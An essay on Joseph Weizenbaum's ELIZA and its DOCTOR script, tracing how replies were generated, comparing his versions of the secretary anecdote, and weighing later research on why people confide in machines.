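# Weizenbaum on how "very deeply" people became emotionally involved with ELIZA's DOCTOR

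## How the DOCTOR program worked and what its users were told

ELIZA was a computer program that carried on a typed conversation in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s, and historians of computing usually count it as the first chatbot. It is best known for DOCTOR, a set of rules that made the program answer roughly as a psychotherapist would. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described his surprise at "how quickly and how very deeply" people who talked to DOCTOR became emotionally involved with the computer. His example was his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed. Writers on chatbots have cited that passage ever since, often when discussing the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than is there.

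How remarkable the users' emotional involvement was depends on how DOCTOR worked and what Weizenbaum had asked them to do with it.

Weizenbaum worked in Project MAC, an MIT research program with money from the US Defense Department. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Project MAC's computer, an IBM 7094, cost $2.9 million and could serve around 30 people at once. Users typed a message on a typewriter, pressed the carriage return twice, and waited for the same typewriter to print the answer in capitals. They had to avoid question marks, because typing one deleted the line.

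The therapist's phrases were stored in a script separate from the ELIZA program, a set of keywords and rules for turning a user's sentence into a reply. Weizenbaum stressed this separation in *ELIZA*, the January 1966 paper that introduced the program. With a different script, ELIZA could talk about another subject or in another language, and Welsh and German scripts already existed. DOCTOR was the script for a Rogerian psychotherapist, a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflects the client's own words back.

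### One reply, step by step

The 1966 paper prints the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can trace a reply by hand. It also includes a sample conversation, the "young lady" dialogue, which an unnamed user begins with "Men are all alike." When she types "It's true. I am unhappy" a few lines later, DOCTOR replies, "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY."

ELIZA first scans the input from left to right for keywords. "It's true" contains none, so the program discards it on reaching the period. In "I am unhappy" it finds two, "I" and "am". Keywords can have a rank, and ELIZA applies the rules for the highest-ranking one. Neither of these has a rank, so it uses "I", which comes first.

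During the same scan the program swaps words. The script replaces "I" with "you" and "am" with "are", which leaves YOU ARE UNHAPPY.

ELIZA then applies decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered pieces. It tries the templates listed under "I" in order. The first requires "you want" or "you need", so it fails. The second is `(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)`, where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the starred bracket stands for any one of the words inside it. It matches, and the fifth piece is UNHAPPY.

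That template has four reassembly rules, which are patterns for building a reply. The first reads I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5, and the second reads DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE 5. ELIZA replaces the number with the fifth piece and prints the result. It takes the patterns in turn, and it had already used the first when the woman typed that her boyfriend says she is depressed, so it answered "I am unhappy" with the second. Nothing in the program represents unhappiness, and it would have handled "sick" the same way.

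If none of the specific templates for the keyword "I" fits, the program uses a last template that always fits but gives weaker replies. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, quotes a user who types "I have no children" and gets the reply YOU SAY YOU HAVE NO CHILDREN. The program has only changed "I" to "YOU" and put "YOU SAY" in front.

The keyword ranks subtly help maintain the illusion. The highest rank in the printed script, 50, belongs to "computer," "machine" and their plurals. A user who mentioned the computer might get DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU or WHAT DO YOU THINK MACHINES HAVE TO DO WITH YOUR PROBLEM, both of which turned the conversation back to the user.

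When ELIZA finds no keyword, it usually gives one of four stock remarks, such as PLEASE GO ON or WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU. But it can also return to something the user said earlier, as it does at the end of the "young lady" dialogue. The woman types only "Bullies," a word ELIZA has no rule for, and the reply brings up the boyfriend she mentioned at the start of the conversation, which looks like real insight.

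ELIZA could return to a user's earlier remark because of a memory rule. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in an input, ELIZA answers as usual and also stores a second reply for later. Near the start, the woman had typed "my boyfriend made me come here". The program swapped the pronouns, put the stock opening DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT in front, and stored the result. Later, when an input had no keyword and an internal counter was at the right value, the program printed the oldest stored reply, which was the one about her boyfriend, even though she had since mentioned her mother and father.

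### Why a therapist

Rules this simple would fail quickly in most conversations. Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which a speaker could know almost nothing about the world and stay credible, and he thought the psychiatric interview was one of the few. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption himself, whether or not it is true. The setting also meant that Weizenbaum didn't have to store facts about the world in the program.

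Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, published in August 1967, put this into a more general account of conversation, reusing much of his earlier wording. A speaker starts with generous assumptions about his partner's knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. He keeps this high opinion as long as he can interpret the replies to fit it. A puzzling reply may even raise his opinion, because he thinks up a subtler reason for it. But once the excuses become too large or start to contradict each other, he may decide that the partner is less clever than he had thought.

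Weizenbaum wrote that any reader who had found the "young lady" dialogue smooth had gone a long way toward confirming his point. Every machine reply except the last responds only to the line just before it, so the reader had supplied the continuity.

Weizenbaum does not seem alarmed by any of this. In 1967 he treated the illusion as an extreme case of something people do with each other all the time, and he called DOCTOR "certainly fun". The 1966 paper does warn that "a certain danger lurks there", but the warning is about credibility, not emotional attachment. People were beginning to base important decisions on computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a machine could seem to have judgment worth trusting.

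### The instruction to first-time users

The 1967 paper also records the instructions new users received before they started typing. They were to imagine that they had a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were actually talking to one, and under no circumstances to leave that role. Weizenbaum admitted that the replies were not always impressive even when users stayed in the role, but that they got worse remarkably fast when users stepped out of it. This is because the script's keywords are guesses about what a patient is likely to say, and a user who talks like a patient keeps using them.

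Someone who follows the instruction will type about unhappiness, parents and fear whether or not he feels anything, so intimate content in a transcript is weak evidence of emotional involvement. The woman who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" may well have been playing her part, since the line fits a consulting room better than a computer laboratory, but neither paper says whether she was.

But pretending to talk to a psychiatrist requires knowing that there isn't one, and some users seem to have forgotten this. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, or what they had been told beforehand. He did recognize that what they were told might matter, and he wanted experiments to determine what role the initial instruction plays.

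### A chatbot or a research platform?

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) starts from that interest in experiments and argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types to them. On this revisionist account, he never set out to build a chatbot, and DOCTOR was only the demonstration.

Shrager begins with the title of the 1966 paper, which presents ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. In a 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku, Weizenbaum had written that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. The 1966 paper also sketches studies. In one, subjects would believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, while the experimenter gradually made the program worse to find the point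 at which they stopped believing it. Shrager's newest evidence is an unpublished outline from the MIT archives, signed by Weizenbaum, for a paper on such experiments. It opens with the observation that people in a conversation can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment.

Shrager also argues that the illusion requires no mental fault in the user. In his view, people constantly assign meaning to what they encounter and could not function otherwise, and they misread a program when they do the same with something that doesn't warrant it. If he is right, the strong language in Weizenbaum's 1976 book, such as "delusional thinking", is a misleading description of what happened when people used the program.

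The case that ELIZA was meant as a research platform is good but not conclusive. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, although a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA for research on two-person communication. The historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him in the 1970s, wrote that he meant ELIZA to simulate or caricature a therapist's conversation with a patient, and Shrager has to treat this as hindsight. The scripts support more than one reading. Hay (2024) compared the published DOCTOR with two earlier drafts and found that Weizenbaum had steadily made it better at hiding its lack of understanding, for instance by increasing the possible replies to the keyword "what" from three to nine. To Hay it looked "almost as if it was built without a plan". Most likely Weizenbaum wanted both to make the program convincing and to study why it convinced people, and his interest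 in studying it grew as he watched people use it.

By 1967 Weizenbaum wanted to move on from DOCTOR, which kept a conversation going even when that meant concealing its misunderstandings. He wrote that the aim should now be to reveal them. He had already replaced the program with a new ELIZA that could calculate and hold three scripts at once. When asked for the area of a ball, it checked whether it should treat the ball as a circle or a sphere. Another script quizzed students on how to synchronize clocks in New York and San Francisco.

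### What the recovered code changed

Few people ever used that later program, or even the first one. Bernie Cosell wrote the version that spread through universities, a copy in the programming language Lisp based on the published paper. Home computer owners got a short BASIC version by Shrager himself, which a magazine printed in 1977. Copies of this second kind typically leave out the memory rule and the ranking of keywords, according to ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA*, a comparison of 27 versions. So anyone who has tried "ELIZA" on a home computer or a website, and wondered how people could take it seriously, may well have used a cruder program than Weizenbaum's users did.

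The original code was missing for about fifty years. In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout in a 1965 folder among Weizenbaum's papers. It is a slightly earlier version than the one in the 1966 paper. Lane and colleagues typed it in, repaired the gaps, and in December 2024 got it running on a simulated IBM 7094. With the published script, it reproduced the "young lady" dialogue almost exactly, which confirms that Weizenbaum's rules generate the printed replies. They had to retype "I'm depressed" as "I am depressed", and one line about the woman's father produced the name of an internal rule instead of a reply. Both problems arose because Weizenbaum had not yet written the functions those lines needed.

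The code also differs from the paper's description on a few points. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA picks at random among four templates when it stores a memory, but Hay shows in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that ELIZA calculates the choice from the last word of the user's input. The same input therefore always gets the same template, and researchers can now work out exactly what a user in 1966 would have read.

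Eight of the people who had studied the code published their findings in *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026). The book's central correction is that ELIZA and DOCTOR are different things. In a summary of the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five versions of the program between 1965 and 1968 or later, along with scripts for teaching mathematics, for psychiatric research, for discussing a poem about Belsen and for parodying Richard Nixon. These scripts lend some support to Shrager's reading, since Weizenbaum would hardly have needed them if he had wanted only an artificial therapist. They are less relevant to the 1976 passage, which is about people talking to DOCTOR. The source code of the later versions, which teachers used with students at MIT and Harvard, is still missing.

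## The 1976 passage and the different versions of the secretary story

In the ten years between the first ELIZA paper and *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum went from building conversation programs to publicly criticizing artificial intelligence. In the book's introduction, he attributes the change partly to three reactions to DOCTOR that had shocked him. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, summarizes them: therapists suggested automated therapy, people wanted private conversations with the program, and people believed it had solved the problem of computers understanding ordinary language. The 1976 passage, on pages 6 and 7, is about the people who talked to the program.

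The 1976 passage opens with Weizenbaum's surprise at how quickly and deeply people became involved with the computer and at "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it", meaning they treated it as if it had human thoughts and feelings. His first example is his secretary. She had watched him develop DOCTOR for months, so he was sure she knew it was just a computer program. But after only a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

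Writers on chatbots repeat the next example much less often, though Talbott (1995) quotes it, along with most of the passage, in *And the Word Became Mechanical*. Weizenbaum suggested he might set up the system to let him examine everyone's conversations with it, say, overnight. People promptly accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. He took this as "clear evidence" that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person.

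The protests are weak evidence that users thought of DOCTOR as a person, since people also object when someone reads their diary. They do suggest that some users had typed things they wanted to keep private, even on a shared research computer. But Weizenbaum doesn't say how many people complained, or whether they had confided in DOCTOR themselves or just disliked the idea of a colleague reading everyone's conversations.

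He also doesn't say whether he went ahead. In *Joe and Eliza*, a later retelling in Invention & Technology, users refuse to let him record them, but the book describes only his suggestion and the protests against it. He did have transcripts of some conversations. In an interview that Lane and colleagues quote, Shrager said that the archive box with the ELIZA code also held many conversations nobody had seen before, "many of them hand edited by Weizenbaum". It is unclear how he got them or whether the users had agreed.

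Weizenbaum then writes that he already knew people form emotional bonds with all sorts of machines, and knew from long experience that programmers often become strongly attached to their computers after only a short time. But he had not realized that a very brief encounter with a fairly simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The phrase "quite normal people" distinguishes DOCTOR's users from the programmers he had just mentioned.

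He ends by saying that this insight made him resolve to think about the relationship between the individual and the computer. Weizenbaum is explaining how he came to write the book, and the secretary is an example of what changed his mind. A writer doing that will naturally choose his most striking case and leave out details that don't help, which is a reason to compare the passage with what he said about her elsewhere.

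### Three tellings

Weizenbaum had already told the story nine years earlier, near the end of his discussion of DOCTOR in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. In that version, his secretary had watched him work on the program over a long period, and one day she asked to talk with it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," Weizenbaum wrote. He watched her type a few sentences, then she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

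Weizenbaum, who died in 2008, tells another version in an undated recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible. He says that he asked the secretary to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to make sure that everything was working properly. After two or three exchanges, she turned to him and made the request.

| Telling | Who began | Before the request | Where Weizenbaum was | What he concluded |
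|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1967 | She asked to try the program | "A few sentences" | Close enough to watch her type | The program succeeds in maintaining an "illusion of understanding" |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | She "started conversing with it" | "Only a few interchanges" | In the room | People become deeply involved, and even short exposure can cause "delusional thinking" |
| Recording in 99% Invisible | He asked her in and sat her at the keyboard | "Two or three interchanges" | Looking over her shoulder | Nothing in the clip; the narrator says that she was entranced |

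The core of the story doesn't change between versions. The secretary always types very little before she asks Weizenbaum to leave, and her words in the recording are the same as in the 1967 paper. This consistency isn't independent confirmation. The podcast's host says Weizenbaum liked to tell the story, and people often settle on fixed wording when they retell one.

The accounts conflict on whether the secretary asked to try the program or Weizenbaum called her in to use it. The 1976 wording, that she started conversing with it, is compatible with the 1967 paper, in which she asked to try it. The recording, in which he called her in, is harder to reconcile with the paper. It's simplest to suppose that his memory changed, though she may have asked one day and been called in on another. The 1967 version should get the most weight because it was written closest to the event. The difference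 matters because a secretary who wanted to try the program was in a different position from one whose boss had called her in to use it.

The book also leaves out that Weizenbaum was watching her type, which both other versions include. In the recording he reads over her shoulder, and in the 1967 paper he is near enough to know that she had typed a few sentences. Someone who has read only the 1976 passage could easily picture him at a desk across the room. The recording also sets the scene in his own office, which would make her request bolder, but neither written version specifies whose room it was.

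The lesson Weizenbaum drew from the story changed most. In 1967 he took the anecdote as evidence that the program succeeded in maintaining the illusion of understanding, then immediately complained that DOCTOR concealed its misunderstandings. He added that people also do this, sometimes out of politeness, but he thought it was a bad general strategy. He drew no conclusion about the secretary's feelings or mental state. In 1976 he used the same request as an example of emotional involvement, in a passage that ends on the subject of delusion.

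The 1967 description fits her better. An illusion can persist in someone who knows the truth, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them. A delusion is usually a false belief that a person won't give up. The only belief Weizenbaum attributes to his secretary, that she was using a computer program, was true. He may have meant "delusional thinking" loosely or had other users in mind.

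Talbott objects to the word on different grounds. He says that the text addressed to the secretary came from a human mind that had considered how to respond to the sort of thing she was typing, so it was not so delusional to assume an intelligence behind the words. This is a fair point about the script, which Weizenbaum wrote, but he had not read her sentences when he wrote it, and the program did not understand them.

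### When Weizenbaum became alarmed

Weizenbaum told the story in 1967 without any sign of alarm, but he evidently found the secretary's request unexpected even then, since he writes that she knew it was a machine and begins the next sentence with "Yet". The journal received the paper in April 1967, so the incident happened at least nine years before the book came out.

Weizenbaum had already written in his 1966 paper that some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test", referring to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a person. An unnamed MIT professor quoted in Invention & Technology remembered being amazed at how far people failed to understand that they were talking to a computer.

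But those people, unlike the secretary, were mistaken about what they were talking to. Someone can believe that a person is typing the replies and feel little about it, or know that it's a program and still not want to be watched. The reports of confused users show that Weizenbaum knew by 1966 how convincing DOCTOR could be, but not whether he had noticed any emotional attachment.

The 1966 paper opens with the remark that a program loses its magic once someone explains how it works. Weizenbaum then says of re-evaluating ELIZA in this way that "few programs ever needed it more." Shrager considers it "exceedingly likely" that Weizenbaum wrote this after seeing people talk intimately to ELIZA, and Shrager may be right about the timing. *The Harvard Review* had already printed an article titled "Conversations with a Mechanical Psychiatrist" in 1965, so people outside Weizenbaum's laboratory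 were hearing about DOCTOR as a kind of therapist. But the sentence shows only that Weizenbaum thought people were overrating the program.

Weizenbaum's alarm seems to have come later, and his own recollections suggest a cause. In another recording that 99% Invisible plays, he says that "the real break" came over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic significance. In a 1972 interview with McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote, he similarly recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge who were "instant converts" and kept urging him to develop the program for their field. After several years of this, a small incident that had once illustrated a point about conversation would look more serious. That is an inference, but it explains why he could tell the story calmly in 1967 and gravely in 1976.

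### The "young lady" dialogue

Weizenbaum never says that the secretary in the best-known story about DOCTOR was the woman who typed "Men are all alike" in the best-known conversation with it. In the 1976 book he introduces the "young lady" from the conversation on page 3, to show how the program works, and the secretary on page 6, to show how people reacted to it. Readers often picture the secretary typing that line because both women are unnamed.

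The dialogue may not faithfully record any real conversation. Berry and Ciston, members of the group that has studied the recovered ELIZA code, compared versions of the dialogue from 1965 to 1976. In a version in the MIT archives dated March 22, 1965, the woman responds to DOCTOR's sympathy about her depression with "He's right. I am unhappy", and then talks about learning to get along with her father. In another early version, which Project MAC also used, her next line is "i need some help, that much is clear". The January 1966 paper has "It's true. I am unhappy", followed by "I need some help, that much seems certain." Weizenbaum kept that wording in 1967 and 1976.

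There are larger differences too. The March 1965 version doesn't mention the woman's mother, who has an important part in the published one. The woman also responds differently when DOCTOR asks whether it pleases her to believe that it is afraid of her.

All of these changes are in the woman's lines. If Weizenbaum had been printing a single session, he might have corrected her spelling, but her mother would not have first appeared in a later version. Berry and Ciston conclude that he tidied the text before publication and probably drew on several conversations. Some of the editing looks purely literary. DOCTOR's reply to the line about needing help repeats only the words "some help", so the reply would be the same whether that much was "clear" or "seems certain".

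The restored program doesn't settle the matter either. Lane and colleagues got replies from it that match the printed ones almost exactly, which suggests that Weizenbaum didn't invent the printed replies. But the program gives the same replies whoever does the typing, so he could have typed a polished set of lines himself and published the result.

The descriptions of the woman also changed. Berry and Ciston found her described as a "distraught young lady" in the 1965 magazine article and a "young lady" in a Project MAC report. In his papers of 1966 and 1967, Weizenbaum called her the "user". In 1976 she was a "young lady" again, and also a "patient". Nothing known about her justifies the word "patient", since Weizenbaum had told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist.

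There are several reasons to doubt that the woman in the published dialogue was the secretary. The secretary asked for privacy after two or three exchanges, while the dialogue has fifteen. It would be odd for a woman who had just sent Weizenbaum out of the room to give him the printout for publication, and odder still for him to print it without her consent. The line about a boyfriend who made her come would also be strange from someone who worked there and, according to the 1967 paper, had asked to try the program. None of this is decisive, because she could have been playing a part or have used DOCTOR more than once.

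A person who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s, however, told Berry and Ciston about being introduced to ELIZA by his secretary during a visit to MIT. This person claimed that the secretary was the original "young lady" and that Weizenbaum had joked about her use of the system. The claim comes from one unnamed person's memory of a visit some twenty years after the dialogue, and Weizenbaum's secretary in the 1980s may not have been his secretary in the 1960s.

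Berry and Ciston also discuss whether the women were fictional or composites of several users. They point out that Weizenbaum loved a "con" followed by a reveal, but that he explained how ELIZA worked and never identified the women. They wonder if the "young lady" was a running joke at MIT. They also suggest that some of the conversations may have come from his contacts with psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital, who published a similar exchange in 1967 that begins with a subject typing "I have been very depressed."

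The doubts are much stronger about the "young lady" than about the secretary, because the surviving variants show that someone reworked the dialogue. Weizenbaum published his account of the secretary within a few years of the event, in a journal that his colleagues read, and some of them would have known her. Berry and Ciston think it is clear that she used ELIZA. They have only Weizenbaum's word for it, but he had little reason to invent her in 1967, when he used the story to make a modest technical point.

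### The search for the secretary's name

Weizenbaum named the psychiatrists and computer scientists whose work he discussed, but not his secretary. In March 2023 Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, asked an online discussion group for the digital humanities whether anyone could find out who she was. McCarty (2023) wrote in *Weizenbaum's secretary* that nobody gave her name in any of the quotations of the anecdote he had seen. This didn't surprise him, given the attitudes of the time, but he thought what she had done was significant and wanted to put her name into print.

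The literary scholar Rebecca Roach also searched for the secretary and described the search in an article for *The Conversation*, but could not name her. Berry and Ciston could not identify her at first either. They checked the MIT archives and published the names of Project MAC's administrative and support staff as likely candidates, 11 for 1963–64 and 25 for 1966–67. The lists give only initials and surnames, and they don't show who worked for Weizenbaum. Berry and Ciston saw the search as a way to correct a record that includes names and photographs of the men of Project MAC but not of the women in the ELIZA stories.

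On August 1, 2024, they added a note to their post saying they now believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty" and were discussing how to name and acknowledge her. They didn't give the name or explain how they had found it. If they are right, she is less likely to have been a composite, though knowing who worked for Weizenbaum would not by itself confirm what happened at the terminal.

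Both of them helped write *Inventing ELIZA*, which MIT Press released in July 2026. The book raises the question of whether the woman in the dialogue was real or Weizenbaum's invention, and notes that the women in the published dialogues and popular stories remain unnamed. The secretary's name still does not seem to be widely known.

No account by the secretary herself is known, nor any record of her explaining why she wanted Weizenbaum to leave. All three versions of the story, including the one sentence she speaks in them, come from him.

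## What the request to leave the room can and cannot show

Weizenbaum used his secretary's request to illustrate a sentence that makes four claims: people became involved with the computer quickly, deeply, and emotionally, and they "unequivocally" treated it as a person.

The story best supports the claim that people became involved quickly. Within a few exchanges, something made the secretary want to be alone. But she had typed so little by then that it is harder to establish how deeply she was involved. Weizenbaum doesn't say how long she stayed at the terminal, whether she used the program again or how she felt afterwards, which are the facts that would show deep involvement.

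It is also unclear whether her feelings were about the computer. The replies may have moved her, or she may just have disliked having someone behind her. If she felt embarrassed, she was reacting emotionally to Weizenbaum rather than to the computer.

The secretary's case doesn't support the claim that users took the computer for a person, since no version of the story suggests that it fooled her. Someone defending Weizenbaum could reasonably use "anthropomorphism" to describe behavior, and say that she acted as if she were having a private talk with a person. But a wish for privacy is weak evidence of anthropomorphism even in that sense, both here and in the protests about recorded conversations.

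### Six explanations of the request

At least six explanations fit what she did. They differ mostly in what they predict about the lines she typed and what she did after Weizenbaum left, and he recorded neither.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She had a delusion about the program | She would have believed that it understood her | Weizenbaum writes that she knew it was a machine |
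| She was attached to it, knowing it was a program | She would have stayed a long time or come back | None either way |
| She was playing a patient | She would have typed invented problems | Weizenbaum gave first-time users this instruction, but doesn't say that he gave it to her |
| She wanted privacy from her employer | She would have sent him away whatever private thing she was typing | He was watching her type |
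| She spoke freely because no person was listening | She would have typed things she wouldn't tell a person | Her lines don't survive |
| She transferred feelings from another relationship | She would have treated the program like someone in her own life | Her lines don't survive |

Delusion is the worst explanation for the secretary's request. It is plausible only in a weak form, in which she knew DOCTOR was a program but lost sight of that for a moment, as people do with characters in a film. Nobody can rule that out, but it is much milder than the "powerful delusional thinking" of the 1976 passage.

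Someone who was only role-playing might still ask for privacy, because acting out a personal crisis in front of your boss is embarrassing even if you made the crisis up and have no secret to protect.

The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that she wanted privacy from her employer. Every line she typed stayed on the paper, where Weizenbaum could read it. This leaves open why she would type anything private with him standing there, but perhaps she hadn't yet. The script asks about family and unhappiness almost immediately, so after two or three replies she could have seen that the questions were becoming personal.

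The idea that the secretary spoke freely because no person was listening goes further, because it makes her knowledge that DOCTOR was a machine part of the explanation. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) raise it in a footnote to *Machine Down*, a history of early research on ELIZA, crediting the sociologist Michael Lynch. They suggest that the anonymity of talking to a machine may have contributed to ELIZA's success. In psychotherapy, institutions and regulations have to guarantee that kind of privacy. In 1967 Weizenbaum had treated the secretary's knowledge as a reason to be surprised by her request. If Lynch is right, that knowledge was a reason for her to confide in the program, and Weizenbaum's presence took away the machine's one advantage over a therapist. This would also explain why people objected when he suggested examining their conversations, since a person would then have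 read what they had told the machine.

In The Guardian (2023), Ben Tarnoff argues that Weizenbaum had stumbled on a computerized version of transference, Sigmund Freud's term for the way patients direct feelings about someone from their past at their analyst. In this version, people attributed understanding and empathy to software. Tarnoff adds that Weizenbaum never used the term but had a long history with psychoanalysis.

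The line "You are like my father in some ways" in the "young lady" dialogue closely fits the transference reading. But Weizenbaum edited that dialogue, and he had been in analysis, so the line may reflect his idea of what a patient would say. Transference is also hard to test as an account of the secretary, because a test would require knowing whom the program reminded her of. And it doesn't explain why she would want Weizenbaum out of the room.

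Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people make sense of each other in conversation, explained users' involvement differently. In the late 1950s he had invited people to try what he described as an alternative form of psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a "counselor" yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems, and after each answer they recorded their thoughts about it. The answers were random, but people still made sense of them, often by working out what the counselor must have "had in mind." Eisenmann and colleagues report that this effort tended to leave them more satisfied with the conversation.

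Garfinkel worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968 and thought something similar was happening. In his view, ELIZA supplied half of each exchange, users did the extra work of making it meaningful, and this work made them invested. He didn't see them as deluded, because participants in any conversation produce its meaning together. This explains well why a long session with DOCTOR could be absorbing. It fits the secretary less well, since she had done so little of that work when she made her request.

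### Other people who used the early programs

The best early evidence that someone could confide in such a program while knowing what it was comes from Stanford. Pamela McCorduck was working there in 1965 as an assistant to the artificial intelligence researcher Edward Feigenbaum when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov visited and asked to see a program called Doctor. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had collaborated with Weizenbaum for a time, had created it. Weizenbaum complained that it was just a version of ELIZA, while Colby said he had added real, if primitive, psychiatric skills.

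The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (2020), which introduces an excerpt from McCorduck's memoir, describes Yershov's conversation with the program. He answered the opening pleasantries by typing that he was tired from traveling and being away from home. The program replied, "Tell me about your family." He then confided intimate worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and others watched.

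McCorduck's account of Yershov is stronger evidence than the secretary story in one respect, because she reports what he talked about. Yershov was also an eminent computer scientist, so he can hardly have thought the machine understood him. But McCorduck leaves some doubt about how serious he was, writing that he was "playing (or not)" with the demonstration. Her memoir appeared in 2019, more than fifty years after the visit.

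In a note, McCorduck cites Yershov as an example of people feeling freer with a computer than with a human therapist. He is an odd example, since he confided in the computer with several people in the room. The secretary asked the only other person in the room, her boss, to leave. If both she and Yershov were emotionally involved, involvement alone doesn't explain why she wanted privacy. Her boss's presence is a more likely reason for the difference.

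Other users were fooled but confided nothing. *A Turing Test Passed* recounts a story told by Daniel Bobrow of the computing firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. A vice president came in one Saturday morning hoping to use the computer for a demonstration, found a note telling him to type all messages into the teletype, and mistook a version of DOCTOR for Bobrow. Its evasive replies made him angry. He had no emotional bond with the program, though he believed completely that he was talking to a person.

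Some people were unimpressed. Jeff Barnett, who worked with a copy of ELIZA at the System Development Corporation, recalled a visit from two psychology professors on Shrager's web page *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021). Both laughed and kept saying the program was perfect, and one eventually explained that it was perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy. Weizenbaum wrote about "people conversing with DOCTOR" without saying how many reacted like this.

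A more systematic source is the work of Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, who worked at a psychiatric research laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital. They ran ELIZA with volunteers and published two papers on the work in 1967. Their script, YapYap, was a slightly modified version of DOCTOR. A human interviewer reacts differently to each subject, but ELIZA applies the same rules to everyone, so the researchers could attribute differences between conversations to the people typing.

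They were interested in communication between two people, not in whether anyone became attached to a computer. As Shrager notes, the question of the machine's intelligence came up anyway, and they regarded arguments about it as a distraction. Still, printouts of their subjects' sessions survive among Garfinkel's papers, and researchers have shown that the YapYap script reproduces the machine's side of them exactly. The printouts are better evidence of what ordinary people typed than the "young lady" dialogue is, because Weizenbaum didn't polish them. Someone could count how often people said anything personal in them, and how soon.

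### Experiments on confiding in a machine

Later experiments, unlike these stories, kept the conversation much the same and changed only what people believed about the listener. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each had a spoken interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked about things like sleep and nodded or offered sympathy. The experimenters told some participants that she was fully automated, and others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. The experimenters also varied who was really in control, independently of what they told participants, so some people who thought they were talking to a computer had a human operator, and vice versa.

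The researchers dropped participants who misremembered what was supposed to be controlling the interviewer, and sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed. That left 154 people, 77 in each group. The researchers then removed nine more sessions because the system had failed. People who believed the interviewer was automated scored lower on a questionnaire about fear of being judged (an average of 16.5 against 18.6) and on a measure of how hard people try to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human was really operating the system made no difference to either score.

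The differences are modest, the second only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers excluded more than a third of the people they had recruited. Both scores measure how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. Lucas and colleagues partly addressed this in a journal article the same year, apparently about the same experiment. Participants who thought they were talking to a computer showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. USC Today went too far in reporting that people were "more honest about their symptoms", since being willing to talk doesn't prove that what someone says is true.

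The experiment supports the idea that people are more open when they think no human is listening. It is less direct evidence about the secretary, because it tested only the belief that someone is observing you, which Gratch and colleagues distinguish from the presence of another person in the room. The secretary had to deal with both. Still, the participants' unprompted remarks closely resemble her request. One said that he or she "would have felt more comfortable if nobody was watching," which does not suggest attachment to the animated interviewer.

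Wanting to talk to a machine is different from benefiting from it. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) tested the benefit in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*. They had 98 people chat online about either their feelings or facts, and told each of them either that their partner was a chatbot or that it was a person. The partner was always a person. People benefited more from talking about feelings than about facts, and the benefit was about the same whichever partner they believed they had.

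So someone can benefit emotionally from talking to what she believes is a machine, which is close to the second explanation in the table. The experiment doesn't show that DOCTOR could have had this effect, because a human wrote all the replies. It also had only 98 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two supposed partners.

Work with language models suggests that people respond differently when they believe they are dealing with a human. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues gave more than 6,000 participants across nine studies AI-written replies under different labels. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Tobias Kleinert and colleagues (2026) had 492 students exchange answers to personal questions in short online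 conversations. On emotional topics, students felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labeled the AI as human.

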